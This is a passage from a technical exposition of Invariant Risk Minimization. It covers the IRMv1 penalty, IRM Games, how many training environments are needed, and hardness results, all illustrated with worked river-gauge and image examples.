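The risk in a mixture of environments is the sum of their separate risks, weighted as in the mixture, even if some of the weights are negative. If the gradient of the risk is zero in every training environment, any weighted sum of those gradients is also zero. An invariant predictor is therefore stationary for all mixtures of the training environments, whereas Proposition 2 guarantees stationarity for only one mixture with no negative weights. Krueger and colleagues base another form of risk extrapolation on this idea, minimising the worst risk over mixtures whose weights may fall to a chosen negative limit. As that limit is lowered, the risks have to become equal,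 because the weights can magnify any gap between them.

A predictor that is stationary in every environment may not exist among all functions of the input. In Example 1, the best rule that uses both variables differs between the two environments. Bottou's remedy is to change the family of functions, for example by allowing only functions of X₁. Choosing Φ restricts the family in this way, and the gradient then measures only changes within it.

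He concludes in his slides that an invariant regression is "optimal far beyond" the positive mixtures, but a point with zero gradient is not necessarily a minimum. For rules of the form a·X₁ in Example 1, the risk is σ²(1 − a)² + σ², which is lowest at a = 1. Weighting the two environments by 3 and −2 gives −10(1 − a)² − 10, which is highest at a = 1. No real environment corresponds to these weights, since it would need a variance of −10. For linear rules with squared loss, the risk under any genuine distribution is convex (bowl-shaped), so a point with zero gradient is a minimum. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. Arjovsky warns that when w is nonlinear, a point with zero gradient may be only a saddle point, where the risk falls in some directions and rises in others.

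Even a true minimum is only the best result among functions of Φ. In World A's third environment, the shape rule is 85% accurate, but a rule that predicts the opposite of what the background suggests would be 90% accurate. The argument also covers only mixtures of the training environments. World A's two training environments can be combined, using weights that sum to 1, to give any match rate for the background, but the match rate for the shape always stays at 85%.

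### When the direct causes give the invariant predictor

To go beyond mixtures, Arjovsky and colleagues consider what causes Y. In both river models, the only direct cause of Y is X₁. They claim that three descriptions identify the same predictor: the one that is invariant across all allowed environments, the one with the lowest possible worst-case risk, and the one that predicts the expected value of Y given Y's direct causes.

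As before, allowed interventions must preserve the expected value of Y given its direct causes and keep its noise within a finite range. They also must not make any variable a cause of itself through a chain of others. Interventions on the gauge rule out every predictor that relies on it, and interventions on rainfall rule out the trivial invariant predictor, "always predict 0". This is the best constant rule in both training environments of Example 1, but not in an environment that fixes X₁ at 5, where the average of Y is 5.

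Arjovsky adds in his thesis that the causal predictor is the only invariant one if the set of environments contains every intervention that does not affect Y. With a smaller set, other predictors may be invariant too. Suppose that in Example 1 only the distribution of rainfall varies, while the noise in Y keeps a variance of 10 and the gauge does not change. The regression on both rainfall and the gauge, which is an effect of Y, then has the same coefficients in every environment, so it is invariant too. Its error is 0.91, compared with 10 for rainfall alone.

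The claim also depends on the noise terms being independent. If an unrecorded factor such as snowmelt affected both X₁ and Y, fixing X₁ by intervention would break part of their relation, and the average of Y for a given X₁ would change.

Causal language does not fit every problem. Arjovsky asks what a causal graph between pixels could even be, and the joint paper gives the example of the ideal gas law, which holds across experiments although it is hard to say which of its quantities causes which. Invariance is still well defined in such cases. *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?* (Koyama and Yamaguchi, 2020) gives a condition under which invariance is the right goal, without requiring a causal graph or a linear model. It considers a feature h(X) for which the whole distribution of Y given h(X) is the same in every environment. This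 requirement is stricter than IRM's definition of invariance, and X₁ in Example 1 would fail it because the noise varies between environments.

The "controllability condition" requires that every possible environment have a modified version, also in the set, in which the rest of the input gives no information about Y beyond what h(X) provides. In the original river model, jamming the gauge at zero produces this modified version. The invariant rule, which is based on h(X), has the same risk there as before, since neither the rainfall nor the river has changed. No other rule can do better in the modified environment, because the rainfall is the only information left. Every other rule therefore has a worst-case risk at least as high as that of the invariant rule.

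Koyama and Yamaguchi illustrate the condition with a photograph of a dog on grass. A photographer could reproduce the wind and lighting in a studio and take the same picture in front of a plain screen, so that only the dog's appearance helps identify it. If the possible environments include studio pictures, a predictor based on appearance has the best worst-case performance. If every animal will be photographed in its natural habitat, the background still helps identify it, and ignoring the background is a mistake. The set of environments can also be too large. If it includes complete darkness, where every picture is black, the animal's appearance no longer indicates its species, and no predictor does well in the worst case.

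## The IRM objective and the algorithm used in practice

Ideal IRM, as Arjovsky and colleagues define it, is a constrained optimisation problem:

minimise over Φ and w: Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: in every training environment e, no other w̄ gives a lower risk R_e(w̄∘Φ)

Here w∘Φ means "apply Φ, then w", and the sum runs over the training environments. The first line minimises the error, and the second constrains the predictor to be invariant.

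### A problem with two levels

The constraint contains a minimisation problem for each environment. Checking a candidate Φ requires finding the best w for it in each environment and seeing whether one w is best in all of them. Any change to Φ changes all of these inner problems. Neural networks learn by many small adjustments, and almost any small adjustment to a representation that satisfies the constraint will violate it. *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) calls the two-level problem "generally infeasible".

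Arjovsky and colleagues therefore train with a simpler objective, IRMv1:

minimise over Φ: Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ · [d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1]² }

Φ now outputs the prediction itself, and w is a single number fixed at 1. The derivative measures whether multiplying every prediction by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the risk in environment e. The constant λ ≥ 0 sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 0 and equal amounts of data from each environment, the objective is pooled ERM.

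### From the constraint to a penalty

The derivation first replaces the constraint with a penalty, λ·D(w, Φ, e), where D measures how far w is from optimal in environment e. Gradient-based training needs a D that changes smoothly with Φ and w.

For a linear w and squared loss, the best w in an environment solves the normal equations, the linear equations that characterise a least-squares fit:

E[Φ(X)ᵀΦ(X)] · w = E[Φ(X)ᵀY]

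Arjovsky and colleagues use Example 1, the river model with varying noise, to show why the obvious choice for D, the squared distance between w and this solution, is a bad one. Let the features be the rainfall X₁ and the rescaled gauge reading c·X₂, and let w = (1, 0), so that the prediction is always X₁. At c = 0 the representation contains no information from the gauge, and w is optimal. At any other c, the least-squares fit uses the gauge, with a large coefficient when c is small. With σ² = 10, the squared distance is 0.826·(1 + 1/c²).

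| c | Squared distance to the best w | Squared error in the normal equations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The distance penalty grows without bound as c approaches the invariant solution at c = 0, where it drops to zero. Gradient descent on this penalty therefore moves c away from 0. The paper states that the penalty tends to zero for very large c, whereas the formula gives a limit of 0.83, but the direction of descent is the same in either case.

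The last column shows the replacement, which avoids solving the normal equations. It substitutes w into them and squares the difference between the two sides. In the example this gives 100c², a smooth curve with its minimum at the invariant solution. For a linear w, the squared difference is zero exactly when w is optimal.

Multiplying Φ by 0.01 and w by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces this penalty by a factor of 10,000. Even the pooled ERM fit could get a penalty near zero in this way. Arjovsky and colleagues prevent this by fixing w in advance and training only Φ. Shrinking Φ then shrinks the predictions too, which raises the loss. Fixing w excludes no predictor, since Φ can absorb any invertible transformation of the features.

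If w can be any fixed non-zero vector, it can be (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores every feature except the first. A single feature is then enough, and w can be the number 1. For linear predictors, Theorem 4 of the paper explains why we can learn something about the representation by multiplying the prediction by 1, even though this leaves the prediction unchanged.

### Theorem 4

Let v be the coefficients of a linear predictor, such as (a, b) for the rule a·X₁ + b·X₂, and let ∇R_e(v) be the gradient of the risk with respect to them. The theorem assumes that each R_e is convex and differentiable. It states that v is an invariant predictor for some linear representation if and only if

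v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 in every environment e.

To prove one direction, take a representation Φ. The predictors built on it by varying w form a subspace that contains v. If v is the best of them in environment e, the gradient in e is perpendicular to the whole subspace, and therefore to v. For the other direction, suppose the condition holds and choose the representation whose only feature is the prediction of v. The predictors built on it are the multiples of v, which form a line. The gradient is perpendicular to this line in every environment, so w = 1 is optimal in all of them.

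A nonzero gradient can satisfy the condition. At the invariant predictor of Example 1, v = (1, 0), the gradients are (0, −20) and (0, −40). Giving the gauge some weight would lower the risk in both environments, but the condition holds because the gradients have no component along v. By the theorem, a suitable Φ must also discard every direction in which one of these gradients points, which here is the gauge.

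### Losses other than squared error

With squared loss, the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w is zero exactly when the normal equation for w holds. The square of this derivative is four times the penalty in the table's last column, and λ can absorb the factor of four. The derivative also exists for other losses, so Arjovsky and colleagues use its square as the general penalty. If Φ has several outputs, they multiply every output by the same w. Arjovsky notes that cross-entropy, like squared loss, is convex in a linear w, so a zero derivative still proves that w is optimal.

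In classification, Φ(x) is a score that the model converts into a probability, and a larger w makes every prediction more confident. The penalty is then zero when no uniform change in confidence would reduce the loss in any environment. In World A, the background rule with a stated confidence of 85%, the right figure for the pool, is overconfident in the first environment, where it is correct 80% of the time, and underconfident in the second, where it is correct 90% of the time. The derivatives of its loss with respect to w are +0.087 and −0.087. The shape rule at 85% confidence has derivatives of zero and the same summed cross-entropy as the background rule, 0.845. The two rules therefore tie under ERM, but the shape rule has the lower IRMv1 objective for any λ above zero.

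### The penalty in Example 1

In the river model the invariant rule has a much higher training loss than its rival, so the size of λ matters. For the rule a·X₁ + b·X₂, the derivative in an environment with noise variance σ² is

v · ∇R_e(v) = 2b² − 2σ² · [(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)]

| Rule (a, b) | Summed risk | Derivative, σ² = 10 | Derivative, σ² = 20 | Summed penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
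| Pooled ERM (0.0625, 0.9375) | 1.875 | +0.586 | −0.586 | 0.687 |
| Invariant (1, 0) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always predict 0 (0, 0) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the ERM solution, the two derivatives cancel because the sum of the risks is at its minimum. IRMv1 squares each derivative before adding them, which prevents this cancellation.

The last two rules are the only linear ones with zero penalty. If the derivative is zero for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, subtracting one equation from the other shows that the expression in square brackets must be zero. Then b² must also be zero, which leaves a(1 − a) = 0, so a is 0 or 1. Of these two rules, (1, 0) is preferred because it has the lower training loss.

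The objective is lower at the invariant rule than at the ERM rule only if λ exceeds 28.125/0.687, or about 41. That comparison leaves out all the other rules. Minimising the objective numerically over every a and b gives the following:

| λ | Best a | Best b | Summed risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.063 | 0.938 | 1.9 |
| 41 | 0.613 | 0.575 | 7.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.918 | 0.235 | 18.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.994 | 0.055 | 26.9 |

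At λ = 41, the best rule is a compromise that still relies heavily on the gauge. Even at λ = 100,000, a gauge stuck at one million would produce a prediction of about 55,000. The penalty is very flat around the invariant rule, because a rule with a small gauge coefficient b can have a penalty as low as 0.8·b⁴. Once λ is large, halving b takes roughly an eightfold increase in λ. Arjovsky and colleagues claim convergence to the constrained solution only for linear w and in the limit of infinite λ, and they do not prove it.

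### Estimating the penalty from minibatches

The penalty is the square of an average, and squaring an average from a small sample gives a result that is too high on average. At the invariant rule in Example 1, the true derivatives are zero, but the contributions of single examples have variances of 400 and 1,600. With a minibatch of 100 examples per environment, the expected penalty is 4 + 16 = 20. For the ERM rule, it is about 2.9, so ranking the two rules by this estimate would put them in the wrong order.

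The remedy is to draw two independent minibatches from each environment, compute the derivative on each and multiply the two numbers. Their errors are independent, so the expected product is exactly the square of the true derivative. Arjovsky and colleagues print a version that multiplies the derivatives of paired examples and adds up the products, which still has to be divided by the batch size. Their code multiplies two batch averages:

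```
initialise Φ and choose λ
repeat:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw independent minibatches A and B from e
        L_A(w), L_B(w) = average loss of w·Φ(x) on A and on B
        g_A, g_B = derivatives of L_A and L_B at w = 1
        total = total + (L_A(1) + L_B(1))/2 + λ · g_A · g_B
    adjust the parameters of Φ to reduce total
```

The number w never changes. The derivatives g_A and g_B depend on Φ, so the last line differentiates them again, this time with respect to Φ. The product of g_A and g_B on a single step can be negative, even though it estimates a squared derivative.

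### What the user has to choose

The weight λ is the hardest choice. Validating on a random split of the pooled data will usually select λ = 0, because ERM minimises the error measured on such a split. The alternative is to validate on an environment that differs from the others. In their experiments with synthetic data, Arjovsky and colleagues used one of three training environments to select λ. Their sample code multiplies the loss by 0.00001 and the penalty by 1, which is equivalent to λ = 100,000 but avoids very large gradient steps.

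Initialisation matters because the objective is not convex, even for linear predictors. In Example 1 with λ = 100,000, the objective has local minima close to the predictor that always outputs 0, with both coefficients below 0.05 in absolute value and a summed risk of about 60. Training that starts near zero can get stuck there. A new neural network often starts with outputs close to zero, so a heavy penalty from the first step may keep it from learning anything useful.

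A common response is to train with little or no penalty at first and then raise λ. In Example 1 this works if the steps are small, because the objective decreases steadily from the ERM solution to the rule in the last row of the table. The paper gives no advice on when to raise λ. Its sample code applies the full penalty from the start, but initialises all coefficients to 1 instead of near zero.

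Noisier environments need larger batches. At the invariant rule, the penalty estimated from two minibatches of 50 in the noisier environment has a standard deviation of 32 around its true value of zero, and λ multiplies this noise. With minibatches of 5,000, the standard deviation is 0.32. The sample code uses all 10,000 examples from each environment at every step, which is seldom practical for a large network. A small environment limits how precisely its own penalty can be estimated, however much data the other environments have.

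### IRM Games

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) keeps the original constraint but uses game theory to look for a solution. Each environment has its own classifier w_e on top of a shared Φ, and the model predicts with the average of these classifiers. The environments are the players, and each in turn adjusts its classifier to reduce the averaged classifier's risk in its own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can reduce its risk by changing only its own classifier.

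Their Theorem 1 states that the averages found at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Suppose two players' classifiers average to w, but some w′ would do better in the first environment. The first player can switch to 2w′ minus the other player's classifier, which makes the average w′, so the original state was not an equilibrium. Conversely, if w is already optimal in every environment, no player can gain by moving. The argument also holds for nonlinear w, which *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (2024) presents as the method's advantage over IRMv1.

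If no invariant predictor exists for the chosen Φ, the game has no equilibrium either. Suppose Φ passes on both inputs of Example 1 unchanged. The best gauge coefficient is 0.909 in the first environment and 0.952 in the second. If both players start at 0.9375, the first moves to 0.881 to bring the average down to 0.909. The second responds with 1.024 to raise it to 0.952, and the first then moves to 0.794. The average keeps alternating between 0.909 and 0.952 while the players' coefficients move further apart.

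Ahuja and colleagues prove that limiting the size of the coefficients restores an equilibrium for linear classifiers, but they guarantee that the equilibrium is invariant only if no player is at its limit. In Example 1 with both inputs, if the limit is 1 or more, the second player always ends up at its limit and the average settles on (0.091, 0.909), the first environment's own regression. The game reaches "predict X₁" only if Φ removes the gauge.

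Ahuja and colleagues nevertheless argue that Φ can often be left as the identity, so that the classifiers work on the raw input. Their theorem compares the identity only with invertible representations, which cannot discard a feature. They also give a proof that the game then recovers the direct causes of Y, but one step of the proof assumes that the noise in Y is unrelated to all the inputs. The gauge reading contains that noise, so the assumption fails there.

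No known method was guaranteed to find the equilibrium of such a game, so Ahuja and colleagues let the players take turns making gradient steps. In one version Φ stays fixed, and in the other the algorithm periodically updates it to reduce the summed risk. They tested both on images in which a colour or a patch of noise predicted the label during training but mostly predicted the wrong label in testing. On coloured digits, the fixed version's average test accuracy was similar to IRMv1's but varied less from run to run. The fixed version averaged 59.9% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, and IRMv1 averaged 62.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. ERM averaged 10.5%.

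Training did not settle in these experiments. On coloured pictures of clothing, training accuracy swung between about 88%, when the average classifier relied on colour, and 75%, when it hardly did. Ahuja and colleagues stopped training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold they set after looking at the accuracy plot. This rule works if one already knows that the more accurate state relies on the spurious feature. *Linear Regression Games* (2020) later addressed the missing convergence guarantee for linear regression, but its title refers only to "approximate" out-of-distribution solutions.

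## How many environments are needed, and how different they must be

In Example 1, which has only two inputs, two environments were enough to leave "predict X₁" as the only useful linear rule with zero penalty. With squared loss, the condition v · ∇R_e(v) = 0 is one quadratic equation in the d coefficients of v, and its solutions form the surface of an ellipsoid through the origin. Each environment has its own ellipsoid, and the invariant predictors lie where all of them meet. Each new environment typically reduces the dimension of this intersection by one. With ten inputs and two environments, an eight-dimensional family of linear rules therefore has zero penalty. IRM picks the rule in this family with the lowest training loss, and that rule may well rely on the gauges.

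### The theorem of 2019

Arjovsky and colleagues prove that enough sufficiently varied environments solve this problem in a linear model:

Y = Z₁ · γ + ε

X = (Z₁, Z₂) · S

Z₁ contains the stable variables, such as rainfall, and γ contains their coefficients. The noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z₁. Z₂ contains variables such as gauge readings, whose correlation with ε may change from place to place. The matrix S mixes Z₁ and Z₂ to produce the observed inputs X, so a single input may blend rainfall and gauge readings. The theorem requires that some linear transformation recover Z₁ from X, but it doesn't require Gaussian data or a causal graph.

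Let r be the rank of Φ, the number of independent features it keeps. The environments are in "linear general position" of degree r if there are more than d − r + d/r of them and if, for every non-zero vector x, the vectors

E[XᵀX] · x − E[Xᵀε], one for each environment,

span more than d − r dimensions. Under this condition, Theorem 9 states that a predictor built on a Φ of rank r is invariant in all environments if it is invariant in the training environments.

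To prove this, let γ now stand for the correct coefficients on the observed inputs, and suppose that training produces a different invariant rule v. By the normal equations, Φ maps the vector E[XᵀX] · (v − γ) − E[Xᵀε] to zero in every environment. But a Φ of rank r maps only a (d − r)-dimensional space to zero, and general position guarantees that these vectors do not all lie in that space, so v must equal γ.

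For ten inputs, the theorem requires more than 19 environments if Φ has rank 1, more than 7 if it has rank 5 and more than 1 if it has rank 10. Higher ranks need fewer environments because the normal equations impose r conditions per environment when Φ has rank r. But the user cannot freely choose a high rank. A Φ of rank 10 discards nothing, so it supports an invariant predictor only if the regression on all ten inputs is the same in every environment, in which case ERM would find it too. If five of the ten inputs are gauges whose scales vary independently, Φ has to discard five dimensions, which leaves it with rank 5 and requires more than 7 environments.

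Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that the general position condition holds with probability 1 if there are enough environments and their matrices E[XᵀX] are drawn from a continuous probability distribution. Real environments may differ in more orderly ways, as in Example 1, where only σ² changes. Those environments never satisfy the condition at rank 1, however many there are. The combination 2X₁ − X₂ is uncorrelated with Y in all of them, so the optimal prediction from it is always 0. IRM still finds the right rule there because always predicting 0 has a higher training loss, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

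Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments were often enough in their experiments. They conjecture that, in those problems, the average label given Φ(X) cannot match across two environments unless Φ has extracted the causal relation. The formula is impractical for images. A 28 by 28 pixel image has d = 784, so a representation of rank 20 would need more than 803 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues could not find a suitable version of general position for non-linear representations.

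### A guarantee without linearity

Toyota and Fukumizu (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Optimality of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove a result for the non-linear case. They divide the input into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and define the set of all environments as every distribution in which the conditional distribution of Y given X₁ stays the same, while everything else may change. Under their conditions, every exact solution of the IRM problem also has the lowest possible worst-case risk across these environments.

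The proof first shows that the best worst-case prediction is the expected value of Y given X₁. It then shows that any continuous representation invariant across all environments must be a function of X₁ alone. Minimising the training loss over such representations gives that expected value.

Several of the conditions are mild. The feature space must have more dimensions than X₁, and the conditional density of Y must be continuous. The training environments must together cover every possible value of X₁. For classification, at least two labels must be possible at each value of X₁. Otherwise, the label could be a fixed function of X₁, and the whole input would then count as an invariant representation. Bottou called invariance vacuous in this case.

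The demanding condition is that a representation is invariant across the training environments exactly when it is invariant across all environments. This assumes there are enough training environments but does not specify how many are needed. Toyota and Fukumizu acknowledge that nobody has found conditions on the training environments that would guarantee this equivalence in their general setting. The next section returns to distributions, constructed by Kamath and colleagues, on which exact IRM does not achieve the lowest worst-case risk.

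### An exact threshold in a Gaussian model

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, asked what happens when there are too few environments. In their model, the label y is +1 or −1, with the same probabilities everywhere. It comes with two groups of hidden features:

- invariant features z_c, Gaussian with mean y · m_c and variance s_c² in every environment
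- environmental features z_e, Gaussian with mean y · m_e and variance s_e², both of which depend on the environment

The learner receives x = f(z_c, z_e), where f mixes the features without losing information. It has unlimited data from each of E environments, so any failure is due to the objective, not to small samples.

Let d_e be the number of environmental features. If f is linear and E > d_e, then, except in degenerate cases, no linear Φ that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero w uses environmental features. If E ≤ d_e and the vectors m_e are linearly independent, some Φ that uses environmental features satisfies the constraint and has lower loss than the best invariant predictor, so even an exact solution to IRM uses environmental features.

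A made-up case with two environmental features shows how this happens. All variances are 1, and the single invariant feature has mean y. The environmental features have means 2y and y in the first environment, and y and 2y in the second. Each environmental feature's relation to the label changes, but their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments. The best weight on such a Gaussian feature is twice its mean at y = 1, divided by its variance. For the sum, this weight is 3 in both environments, so the sum passes IRM's test. In a third environment, the means are −2y and −y, so the sum has mean −3y.

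| Rule uses | Accuracy, env. 1 | Accuracy, env. 2 | Accuracy, env. 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| invariant feature | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| sum of environmental features | 98.3% | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| both | 99.0% | 99.0% | 6.8% |

All three rules satisfy the constraint, and IRM selects the last because it has the lowest training loss. Here, ERM learns the same rule from the pooled data.

The general proof requires a combination of the d_e environmental features whose best weight is the same in every environment. Each environment adds one equation for d_e unknowns, so a solution exists as long as E ≤ d_e and the means are linearly independent. With more environments, the equations usually have no common solution. In the example, a further training environment with means y and y would rule out the sum, because its mean there is 2y rather than 3y. An environment with means 3y and 0 would not rule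 it out, because the sum still has mean 3y. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume that such coincidences do not occur.

The same reasoning suggests that the number of environments needed depends on how many independent directions environments can differ in. If a hundred environmental features shift along the same three directions in all past and future environments, four suitable environments are enough. This fits World A, which has one unstable feature and where two environments are enough.

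Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that a predictor using only environmental features can satisfy the constraint and be more accurate in training than the invariant predictor, as in the second row of the table. This happens whenever its combination of environmental features separates the classes more clearly than the invariant features do, provided the labels are not extremely unbalanced. In simulations with randomly drawn means and unit variances, this advantage lasted until E was about d_e − d_c, where d_c is the number of invariant features. With 100 environmental and 10 invariant features, that is about 90 environments.

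One test of the threshold used three invariant and six environmental features. The invariant features allowed 71.9% accuracy, and the environmental features allowed 99.8% on data like the training data. With up to six environments, IRM performed about as well as ERM and failed as badly when the environmental means changed sign. It did occasionally find the invariant solution with exactly six. With more than six, it did far better than ERM when the means changed sign, but optimisation was unstable and often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

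Their bound improves on the 2019 theorem in this model because it depends on the number of environmental features rather than the number of pixels. It still requires many environments when there are many such features. It also shows what goes wrong when there are too few environments, which the earlier result did not.

### When the features are non-linear

For non-linear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves well on the training data and badly elsewhere. They draw balls in the space of environmental features, one around each training mean for each label. Φ outputs only the invariant features inside the balls and all the features outside them, so the predictor equals the best invariant one inside and the ERM solution outside.

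In high dimensions, Gaussian data lie at a nearly constant distance from their mean, so moderately sized balls contain almost all of them. With 100 environmental features of unit variance, a typical example lies about 10 units from its mean. Balls of radius 14 then miss at most about four training examples in a million. The constructed predictor's IRMv1 penalty is tiny because it depends on those few examples, and its loss on them is lower than the invariant predictor's. The objective may therefore favour the constructed predictor, and telling the two apart would take a number of examples that grows exponentially with d_e, the number of environmental features.

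If a new environment's mean is far from all the training means, almost none of its data falls inside the balls. With ten training environments and a distance of at least 44, the bound implies that the predictor matches ERM on more than 99.9% of the new examples. If the environmental features there strongly indicate the wrong label, and the ERM classifier worked reasonably well in each training environment, the predictor's error exceeds 97%. Corollaries extend both the linear and the non-linear results to risk extrapolation and similar methods.

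This proves that a bad predictor with a nearly optimal objective exists, but not that gradient descent on a neural network would find it. The construction also relies on a problem common to all flexible learners, which is that no training data constrain the model outside the balls. According to the dialogue in the 2019 paper, there is no reason, without prior knowledge, to expect accuracy outside the region that the training inputs cover. IRM tries to address this by assuming a simple w, but a flexible Φ can supply all the complexity that w lacks. Toyota and Fukumizu avoid the problem by requiring exact and continuous invariances that hold everywhere if they hold in training.

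Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM works only if the training environments nearly cover the space of possible environments, and that ERM or robust optimisation would then work equally well. This conclusion is too strong for problems like World A. Its training data contain every combination of shape and background, so there are no unseen combinations on which a bad predictor could behave differently, yet pooling the data still obscures which feature is stable. The bad predictor they construct is a concern mainly when there are many environmental features and new inputs are unlike any in the training data.

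### Getting by with two environments

The threshold E > d_e applies to IRM's constraint, which compares only the best predictors. Other comparisons can work with fewer environments. Suppose the variance s_e² differs between two environments in the Gaussian model with linear f. Then, among examples with the same label, any linear feature that depends on z_e has a different variance in each environment. The features whose variance stays the same are exactly those built from z_c, so two environments are enough to identify them, however large d_e is. Invariant-feature subspace recovery methods use comparisons of this kind.

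This works only because the model assumes that the distribution of the invariant features given the label is the same in every environment. That assumption fails in Example 1, so the comparison would select the gauge there, as conditional matching does.

A second way to reduce the number of environments needed is to assume that the stable variables are among the observed inputs, unmixed. The learner then chooses a subset of inputs and cannot freely blend them first. In the two-feature case above, the best weight on the first environmental feature alone is 4 in the first environment and 2 in the second, while the best weight on the second feature alone is 2 in the first environment and 4 in the second. The best weights on the pair also differ between environments. Every subset containing an environmental feature fails the test that the blend passed, with or without the invariant feature.

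*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a least-squares method by Fan and colleagues. The method assumes that Y is a linear function of some of the inputs, plus noise uncorrelated with them. For every subset of inputs that contains a variable correlated with this noise in the pooled data, regressing Y on that subset must give different coefficients in at least two environments. Any finite number of environments that meets this condition is enough, and the estimates are then as precise as those of ordinary linear regression can be.

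Two environments can still fail the condition by coincidence. In one example from Gu and colleagues, rainfall and the noise in the river each have variance 0.5, and the gauge has scale ½ in one place and 2 in the other. The regression of the river on the gauge has coefficient 0.4 in both places, since s/(s² + 1) is the same for a scale s and for 1/s. Rainfall and the gauge therefore both look invariant. Their summed errors are also equal (0.5 + 0.5 for rainfall, 0.8 + 0.2 for the gauge), so the training loss does not favour either. A third place with a scale of 1 would rule out the gauge, because its coefficient there is 0.5. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) gives similar synthetic examples, in which two sets of features are invariant across two environments but only one remains invariant when a third is added.

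*Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (2026) states how diverse the environments must be for such a choice of variables. Leaving out a stable variable must break invariance, and so must adding a spurious one. The environments must also rule out cases where spurious variables compensate exactly for missing stable ones, as the gauge does in the example with scales ½ and 2.

Even ideal environments may leave several invariant sets of variables. *What Environment Invariance Identifies* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions on the environments, a set is invariant exactly when it contains all direct causes of Y and none of its direct or indirect effects. The smallest such set contains only the direct causes. The extra variables in larger sets do not harm prediction, because a variable that is not an effect of Y adds no information about Y once all the direct causes are known.

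### The cost of searching

Fan and colleagues' method has to search a number of subsets that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Gu and colleagues show that this is probably unavoidable in general. They consider two environments with known covariances, so there is no sampling error, and ask whether any non-empty set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both. This problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every instance would also give fast algorithms for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

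The proof translates a standard logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a regression problem. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies them all. Seven of the eight ways to fill in a clause make it true, and each of the seven becomes one input variable. The regression also has one extra input. In the first environment the inputs are uncorrelated, and every coefficient is 1 whichever subset the regression uses. In the second, correlations between inputs that contradict each other push the coefficients away from 1. A subset is invariant, meaning that its coefficients are equal in both environments, only if it contains the extra input and one input per clause, with no contradictions. Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one invariant subset.

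The problem remains hard even if the correct set is identifiable, although the result is then slightly weaker. Unless P = NP, every fast approximation algorithm also has instances on which its relative error stays above a bound that shrinks only slowly with the number of variables, and more data do not remove this error. The theorem describes worst cases, so it does not rule out fast methods for problems with additional structure, or exhaustive search when there are few variables. It also applies to subsets of observed variables. For the linear representations that IRM learns, the ellipsoids show that two environments usually leave many invariant predictors, and the difficulty is choosing the right one.

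As a compromise, Gu and colleagues propose to minimise

pooled squared error + c · Σ_j u_j · |b_j|

where b_j is the coefficient of input j and c sets the strength of the penalty. The weight u_j measures how much predictions involving that input vary across environments. In the cheapest version, it compares regressions on input j alone. In the original river model, rainfall therefore gets a weight of zero, while the gauge incurs a penalty. With a large enough c, this version recovers the stable variables exactly if they are uncorrelated with one another in every environment. Otherwise a stable variable's own coefficient can shift because its correlation with another one shifts. More expensive versions compare regressions on larger subsets and need weaker assumptions.

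Setting c between zero and this large value gives a predictor between ERM and the invariant rule. Gu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a background that matches the animal 95% of the time in one country and 70% in another may still be useful in a third.

### Measuring diversity

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that the diversity of the environments matters more than their number. It measures diversity by a "separation", roughly the largest difference between environments in the average value of a spurious feature, given the invariant ones. If the separation is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the invariant features. Otherwise, in a linear Gaussian model where spurious features shift with the label, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to 1/(E · separation²), where E is the number of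 environments. Halving the separation therefore quadruples the data needed from each environment, while doubling the number of environments halves it and leaves the total unchanged.

The number of environments still matters. A large shift in one feature gives no information about the others, so Zhou and colleagues also require the differences between environments to cover every spurious direction. The differences among E environments span at most E − 1 dimensions, so their formula applies only if E exceeds the number of spurious dimensions. Rosenfeld and colleagues found the same threshold.

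Zhou and colleagues also give a hardness result for two environments that covers directions as well as subsets. Exhaustive search recovers a single invariant direction from a moderate number of examples, but any fast algorithm for finding it would solve another search problem that they assume is hard. They do not derive that assumption from an established one, so their result is more tentative than that of Gu and colleagues.

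As a practical check, they suggest computing each feature's correlation with the label in every environment, finding the range of those correlations for each feature, and taking the median range across all features. In World A, the background's correlation with the label is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other, a range of 0.2, while the range for shape is zero. A low median may mean the environments are too similar for any invariance method to work. But a low median can be misleading, because the median is near zero whenever more than half of the features are stable, even if the rest vary widely.

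## Where the practical algorithm departs from the principle

Collecting data from more environments would fix many of the failures described so far. But IRMv1 can fail even with infinitely many environments and unlimited data from each, because it checks only whether 1 is the best multiplier for the prediction, not whether some other function of the features would do better. Other failures come from the invariance principle itself and would remain even with an exact solution to the ideal IRM problem.

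### The two-bit example

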